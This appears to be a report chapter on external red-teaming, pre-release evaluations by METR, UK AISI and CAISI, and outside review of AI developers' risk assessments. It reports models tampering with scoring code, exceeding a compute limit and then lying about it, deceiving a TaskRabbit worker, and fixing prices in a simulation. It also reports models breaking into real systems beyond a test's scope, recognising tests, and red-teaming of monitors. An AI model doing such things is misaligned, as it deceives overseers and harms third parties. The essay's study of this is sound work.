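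But Microsoft stood to gain from a successful launch, so it had a motive to play down in public what its team told OpenAI in private. OpenAI lists the absence of conflicts of interest among its criteria for joining the Red Teaming Network. Ahmad and colleagues count independence among the main benefits of external red-teaming because it reduces real or perceived conflicts. Microsoft's test could provide expertise but not independence, so it is best classed as testing by a business partner. A reassuring public statement from Microsoft's team deserves little more weight than one from OpenAI.

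### What a quiet exercise proves

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent exercises and the research literature. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". Without a standard, a developer can truthfully announce that experts red-teamed its model, regardless of how long they spent on it or how many of their findings it fixed. At a 2024 workshop covered by the blog Freedom to Tinker, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained more broadly that AI companies write their own tests and grade themselves.

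Microsoft's team acknowledges the scepticism but replies that red-teaming imitates real attacks on a whole product, and so goes beyond standard tests of the model alone. OpenAI's experience supports this. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a fault that few people would have thought to test for.

Each side is right about a different use of red-teaming. When a tester gets a dangerous answer from a model, the company has something to fix, whoever the tester was. But a test that finds little reassures outsiders only if they know who the testers were, which version they had and how long they tried. The White House commitments combined the two uses, describing red-teaming as both a guard against security threats and a way of ensuring public confidence. Publishing details of the tests would help with public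 confidence. Ahmad and colleagues list some that developers could disclose, such as the versions tested, the dates of testing and the testers' backgrounds.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now uses the term "red-teaming" more narrowly. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it for stress-testing particular safeguards and collecting data for new tests, and calls much of what White did in 2022 "expert probing". For GPT-5, biology experts tested their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. The open-ended work therefore continued under another name, so anyone checking whether developers have kept up red-teaming would undercount it by searching for that word.

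Developers have automated some red-teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a method in which one model generates forbidden requests and the company trains a second to trick ChatGPT into answering them, rewarding attacks that succeed and differ from earlier ones. This is faster than hiring people, but a company can do it without outsiders. As models improve, human experts also need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

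In 2026 outside experts also began red-teaming inside the developers' offices. METR and Redwood Research looked for ways that agents could evade OpenAI's internal monitors, and had far deeper access than the GPT-4 experts did. The red-teaming in 2022 was more limited because of the terms OpenAI offered, not because of the method itself.

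## Independent testing of models before release

Before a release, organisations such as METR and SecureBio run their prepared tests on a model that the developer may still be changing. In the documented cases, they have rarely had more than three weeks for testing.

### From checkpoint to system card

The evaluator usually starts with a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results.

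Before testing, the developer and the assessor agree on scope and confidentiality. OpenAI requires a non-disclosure agreement and offers every assessor compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, and the compensation never depends on the results. METR accepts access and free use but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The evaluator then connects the model to a *harness*, software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. The evaluator also needs to read records of the attempts, because a score alone can mislead. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, one task was to make a program for graphics chips run faster. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timing functions so that the program appeared implausibly fast. METR counted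 successful cheating as failure when it estimated what o3 could do.

Other organisations tested o3 for different risks. In one scenario, Apollo Research gave the model a limit of 100 computing credits for an urgent job and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and told a simulated administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

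The last step is to summarize weeks of work in a few paragraphs of the system card. For o3, OpenAI wrote the summary of METR's report, and METR also published the full report. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

Developers' summaries of external testing sometimes leave out the testers' caveats. METR used five tasks to investigate whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic states in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and that external testing "produced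 findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but someone who reads only the summary could mistake METR's work for a check on the threshold.

A developer's contract can also limit what an evaluator publishes on its own. Sample terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 treat the outputs of any model version as confidential if that version is not public when the evaluator wants to publish. Read literally, the terms require OpenAI's written approval to publish outputs from an early checkpoint, even after the finished model is released.

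Results from a checkpoint may also not hold for the released model. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to fit the final model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A reassuring result is safer to rely on in that case than when the developer improves the model after the test. thezvi also complains that METR seems to have run so few tests of its own that its evidence verges on anecdote. METR's summary relied partly on Anthropic's reports of how the model did on internal research tasks.

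### An early start, a lull and a return

ARC Evals, now called METR, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude before their release in early 2023. In one trial described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. ARC Evals concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune GPT-4 and had no access to the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some relevant respects.

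In 2024, AI Lab Watch found no sign that METR had received special access to any model since GPT-4 and Claude 2. On its website at the time, METR described its early work as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with developers. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entries between the report on GPT-4 and Claude of 17 March 2023 and the report on GPT-4o of 7 August 2024, which came almost three months after OpenAI launched that model.

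Google DeepMind gave outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 for what it called "a number of weeks". That may have been longer than most later evaluators got, but the outside groups had only a version with safety training and could not fine-tune it.

AI Lab Watch mentions some possible reasons for the lull. Anthropic said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support, though AI Lab Watch could not see why providing API access should be hard. Sharing an unreleased model also raises the risk of leaks. This worry has some basis, since METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. No rule required developers to continue, either. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that independent audits before release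 were important and that it would say more that year, but AI Lab Watch found that it never elaborated beyond mentioning that it had shared GPT-4 with METR.

The lull counts against the premise of Retention, although what lapsed was an informal trial. The public record may also be missing private tests.

Testing resumed in September 2024 with OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. Apollo also tested o1. Over the next year METR evaluated GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 in partnership with their developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It also used SecureBio's virology test.

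Developers have continued to have outside evaluators test models before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design as pre-release testers. Both also tested Mythos 5.2, as did UK AISI, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### How long the testers had

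Developers and evaluators sometimes state how long a test lasted. miclchen collected these statements up to April 2026 with the help of an AI model, spot-checked them and quoted the originals. The figures for o3 and Opus 4.6 match those models' system cards, and the figure for Opus 5.5 comes from METR. The other figures come only from miclchen's quotations.

| Model | Release | Tester | Stated testing period |
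|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
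| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these periods clearly reaches the EU Code's norm of 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release. However, METR reported only three weeks of work, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until launch day.

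Comparing testing times across evaluators is risky. SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5 included a weekend and covered two checkpoints, but prepared biology questions may take far less time to run than software tasks that take a model hours. It is fairer to follow one evaluator's work with one developer, and these comparisons show no steady trend towards longer tests. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days, while METR's time with Anthropic's models roughly doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5.5.

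A shorter test can be enough when a model differs little from one already tested. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, which it had already judged unlikely to pose the risks it was studying, so it mainly had to check that nothing important had changed. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

The table also leaves out every test whose length nobody published, including METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that disclose the length may give testers more time than others do, or may just write longer system cards. The table does not include how many people worked on each test or how much time they lost to broken software and changing checkpoints.

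The pace of releases makes longer tests harder. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards. An evaluator who wanted 20 business days with each model before release would have had to start testing Opus 5.5 before finishing the earlier model.

### An evaluator declines to reach a conclusion

Apollo received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In the summary Anthropic published in the system card, Apollo states that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's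 alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

Apollo's reasoning applies to any test of behaviour that the model recognises as artificial. Running the same scenario more times does not help, so the evaluator needs either scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real work or a way to examine the model's internals.

UK AISI did report findings on the same model, Opus 4.6, after its three working days. It found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors, but it was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests. When UK AISI asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo and UK AISI used different scenarios, which may explain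 why the model commented on the testing much more often in Apollo's.

UK AISI listed this as a limitation and reported its results anyway, while Apollo thought its own results would mislead. Both choices are defensible, because UK AISI's conclusion was narrow and came with caveats. But Apollo's decision prevented readers from treating its name in the system card as an endorsement.

A third outside test of Opus 4.6 revealed behaviour that the test was not designed to detect. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result to date, partly by proposing to fix prices with competitors and by promising a customer a refund that it then decided not to send. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise profits, so the result does not show how it would act under ordinary instructions. But Anthropic advised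 developers to be more careful about telling it to do whatever it takes than they had been with earlier models.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### When tests reached real systems

A test of hacking ability is most informative when it resembles a real attack, so evaluators often ask developers to switch off the filters that block hacking requests. In July 2026, this kind of testing led models to act on systems outside the test at two organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both cases on 4 August.

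UK AISI had started a routine evaluation on 25 July in a *cyber range*, a set of simulated networks that the models were supposed to break into. It disabled the filters and gave the models access to the live internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack, but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

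In one of the two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, the model made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. That setup failed, and nobody found evidence that a real system had contacted the server. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

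The second case took place at Irregular, a cybersecurity company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, and they did have access. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used login details there. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began work on a guide to running such tests safely.

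OpenAI promised to review its own rules for outside testing within weeks. The review was to cover how it identifies risky tests, when evaluators may have internet access or weakened safeguards, how they isolate and monitor the models, when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident. OpenAI planned to tighten the rules, but its announcement did not yet include the new ones.

Stricter containment can make a test less realistic. UK AISI had good reason to allow internet access, because a model that cannot download tools may look less dangerous than it is. The Irregular test, however, was never supposed to connect to the internet, so better checks on the setup would have prevented the incident without making the test any less realistic.

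The incidents also showed how models behave when they have an incentive to exceed a task's limits, which the planned tests had not measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

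### Whether release is the right moment to test

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could steal the model's weights, whether or not the company sells access to it. Employees could misuse the model in secret. Or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test in the weeks before launch cannot prevent harm that internal use has already caused, and it does little to prevent theft. METR adds that a company can withdraw a model from the public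 or from its own staff, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

METR considers testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. It also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely. It calls for better security and internal monitoring, more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

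The argument was largely hypothetical when METR made it, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed to METR actual incidents of misbehaviour from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside test just before launch could at best have confirmed that the model was capable of such misbehaviour.

Developers have responded mostly through their actions, and Anthropic has conceded a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the company's review of models before internal use and notes on how it covers unreleased ones. It claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use, which is close to METR's view. But a company's own review is not independent, and METR had asked for scrutiny by outside experts.

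There is still a practical case for testing at release. A launch has a date and a system card, so outsiders can see whether a test took place. Internal use can begin gradually, with one team trying one checkpoint, and the public may never hear of it. Release is also when malicious customers become a danger, and METR accepts that testing beforehand can prevent much of that harm. METR's argument is much stronger for theft and misbehaviour inside the company.

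METR's work has shifted in the direction it recommended. For 2026, its website lists two summaries of pre-release evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, and two red-teaming exercises, at Anthropic and OpenAI, that targeted the companies' monitoring of their internal agents.

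## Testing by governments

Government institutes test unreleased models much as METR and SecureBio do, running prepared tasks on an early checkpoint, usually with little time. Unlike those groups, the institutes take no fee from the developer, can use classified knowledge, and belong to a state that may later use its power over the company.

### What a state brings to a test

A tester judging whether Heron would help someone build a biological weapon would want to know where real attempts have failed, and much of that information is secret. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists national security expertise as the only extra benefit of tests run by states. The institute adds that tracing how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might misuse it.

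Taxpayers fund the institutes, so the institutes do not lose a client when they report an unwelcome finding. Developers may still contribute in kind. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised computing power and technical staff to support the US government's testing.

A nonprofit alarmed by a model can publish its findings, if its contract allows, or decline to work with the company again. A government can also pass laws, cancel purchases or restrict exports. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

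Government testers do not depend on developers for money, but they are not necessarily neutral, because governments have their own interests. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists gaining a clear view of international AI competition as one purpose of the testing. The US government is also a customer that has quarrelled with a developer it tests. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

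### What the companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government founded the first state institute for testing AI at the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seven more countries had set up their own by late 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), which describes the British institute as the only one with ample resources.

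In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) said that only the developers themselves had tested new models until then, although ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 earlier that year. He announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had.

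In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI recognise the importance of collaborating on tests. No company commits to handing over a model for testing. Most of the specific plans are for governments, which intend to build their own testing capacity, ensure that outside evaluations take place and share the results. On the day of the agreement, UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the terms were voluntary or binding.

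The gap between the speech and the text soon led to a dispute. In spring 2024, Politico reported that the UK AI Security Institute could not get access to some companies' unreleased models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* put the number of such companies at three of the four major developers. In May, the UK AI Security Institute gave a more positive account, saying it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley.

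In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the reported difficulties, if accurate, were a major concern. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, summarise the findings, and state whether developers had made changes or refused to. It also wanted the government to name any company that had denied access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the promised models, but got no reply.

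A company that withheld a model broke no specific promise in the published text, though it fell short of what Sunak had announced. The companies may have given him firmer assurances in private, but nobody has published any. The institute therefore expected access but could not enforce it.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. They promised external red-teaming and agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They could withhold sensitive details from the public but were expected to share more with trusted bodies such as governments. A company could therefore meet its commitment on government testing by disclosing that none had taken place.

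In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking these promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without key safety information. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the accusation. TIME magazine established that UK AISI did not have access to the model before its release, according to a forum post, *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute, evidently after release. The Seoul promises support the complaint about missing information better than the one about late access. They did not rule out giving the institute access after release, though this disappointed anyone who had believed Sunak's speech.

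### The American agreements and the test of o1

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and shared the results with the US institute.

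Their joint test of OpenAI's o1 that autumn shows how governments can bring in their own experts. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the government's cybersecurity agency helped the US institute with the hacking tests. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and published an overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on 18 December.

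They ran separate tests and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Tester | Task | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI | Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| US institute | Improving other AI models (average score) | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI | Software engineering | 50% | 67% |
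| UK AISI | General reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes disagreed about whether o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors. The American result rests on a difference of four challenges out of 40 (18, or 45%, against 14, or 35%), and NIST warns that small differences may be noise. The version they tested also had trouble using software tools. Both teams worked around this, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. Even with classified knowledge and government experts, the institutes faced the usual difficulties of testing an unfinished model in a hurry. UK AISI estimates that a very thorough assessment can take several weeks, but it later had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

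UK AISI chose not to publish its biology results, so the overview omits them. The American biology results covered multiple-choice research questions, on which o1 did about as well as the best comparison models. Withholding dangerous details is reasonable, but UK AISI did not tell readers whether the results worried it.

### New names and a summer with OpenAI

On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US institute became CAISI later that year. Their emphasis also changed. UK AISI's earlier priorities had included effects on society, such as whether models can manipulate people's beliefs. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) focuses on finding vulnerabilities and strengthening safeguards. The Trump administration told CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector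 from threats such as hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

Government testing continued after the change, and the work with OpenAI became more in-depth. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects that differed considerably from pre-launch testing.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and it then attacked the version OpenAI released in July. The team found two new security flaws. At first it thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them, but it then found a way to combine the flaws with a method of misleading the AI, which worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of a user's session. CAISI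 reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

UK AISI's work began in May and concerned safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger
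- the option of having some protections switched off, so that testers could examine the others separately.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The teams met roughly every week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its filters. It does not say that it fixed every problem, and it gives no repair times for these reports, so the one-day figure applies only to CAISI's discovery. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings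 that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

Repeated rounds made the testing more useful than a single test because the institute could check whether a fix still worked. However, almost all the public information about the testing comes from OpenAI. UK AISI and NIST confirmed the collaboration in short notices and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

Companies may also have had political reasons to cooperate. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw OpenAI and Anthropic's growing ties with the institutes as part of an effort to hold off strict rules. Such a motive is compatible with good technical work, and the ChatGPT Agent flaws were real whatever OpenAI's reason for inviting CAISI.

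On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. NIST says developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. The announcement doesn't include any results.

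carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a course correction under pressure, by an administration that had spent a year dismantling its predecessor's safety policies. The essay defends early testing for hacking risks but warns that, without legal limits, deadlines and a right of appeal, it could turn into licensing. That danger became concrete within six weeks.

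### Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave the NSA 60 days to lead the development of secret tests of hacking ability, which would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials were also to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government such models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A clause specified that this section of the order did not authorize compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers who stayed out might still come under informal pressure.

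A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

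On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the shutdown the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same, and argued that the method gave no access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic had a strong interest in these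 conclusions, but the Commerce Department published no technical rebuttal.

The company trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The company reported that government testers at CAISI had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had led the government to act, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

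On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Public access returned the next day.

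### Whether testing stayed voluntary

No law required Anthropic to submit Fable 5 for testing before launch, and the June order did not change that. But the order's clause against licensing limited only the powers in one of its sections. Export controls rest on separate authority, and they imposed a licence requirement for 18 days. In practice, Anthropic could not re-release Fable 5 until several agencies were satisfied. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

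The word "approve" fits poorly with the institutes' own view of their tests. UK AISI had written that the science was too immature for certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe.

OpenAI's case is perhaps better evidence of pressure, because Wingrove and Metz mention only a request, not an order. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, and OpenAI did so. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will find such a request hard to refuse.

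Both companies objected to case-by-case decisions. OpenAI did not want government control over access to become the long-term default, and Anthropic asked for a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI. Bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory. The companies' support for formal rules is easy to understand after June, because voluntary testing had neither protected Anthropic from a sudden ban nor given the government a settled way to decide how serious a jailbreak was.

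### A deeper commitment or another kind

OpenAI gave UK AISI a great deal of access and information, and about three months to use them. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 that same summer. But METR had published its own full report on o3 earlier in the year, whereas the public learned the details of UK AISI's work through OpenAI. Overall, neither arrangement was clearly deeper.

As with developers' own tests, there is a good case for keeping some results secret, and users benefit when a flaw is fixed even if they never hear about it. But a government could publish which models an institute tested, for how long, and whether the developer acted on the findings, without revealing any dangerous answers. The MPs asked for roughly this information in 2024.

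Government testing is therefore better understood as a different arrangement from private evaluation, in which the developer shows its model to the state and the state decides what everyone else may know. Governments also began testing separately, without waiting for nonprofits to establish the practice. UK AISI ran its first pre-release test in early 2024, during the lull in METR's work.

Government testing gives the premise of Dependence more support. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent grew out of a year of model evaluations with OpenAI, and people who already knew the company's systems could attempt harder work. The agreements also outlasted a change of administration, which is some evidence for Retention, although their terms and purpose changed.

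Anthropic's promise after the Fable 5 episode is harder to classify. The company said it would give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It presented this as building on nearly two years of cooperation, but it made the promise on the day the government lifted the ban. It did not specify how long the government would have with each model or who would decide which models qualify.

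## Outside review of companies' own risk assessments

Nonprofits and government institutes test what a model does. In 2025, METR also began reviewing how a developer reasons from such tests to the conclusion that its models pose little risk. Test results alone can't justify that conclusion. For example, if a model fails at tasks that resemble sabotage, its developer can call the risk low only by assuming that the model was trying and that real sabotage would be at least as hard as the tasks. An outside reviewer examines the support for each assumption.

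### The pilot review

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for obligations the company's safety framework might later impose. It considers nine ways Claude Opus 4 could help bring about a later catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research or hiding flaws in code for a future model to exploit. It argues that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

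On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft with the planned redactions marked. Soon afterwards it shared a critique by Anthropic staff. METR could question employees in a shared chat channel. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. This reuse gives the premise of Dependence some support, since a method carried over from pre-release testing to outside review, and from one company to another.

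A company can fill in a checklist incorrectly, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview offers little protection against a company that wants to mislead its reviewer.

METR's written follow-up questions had more effect, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

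METR also reviewed the redactions, asking whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic did not publish the estimate itself, and METR could not verify it directly.

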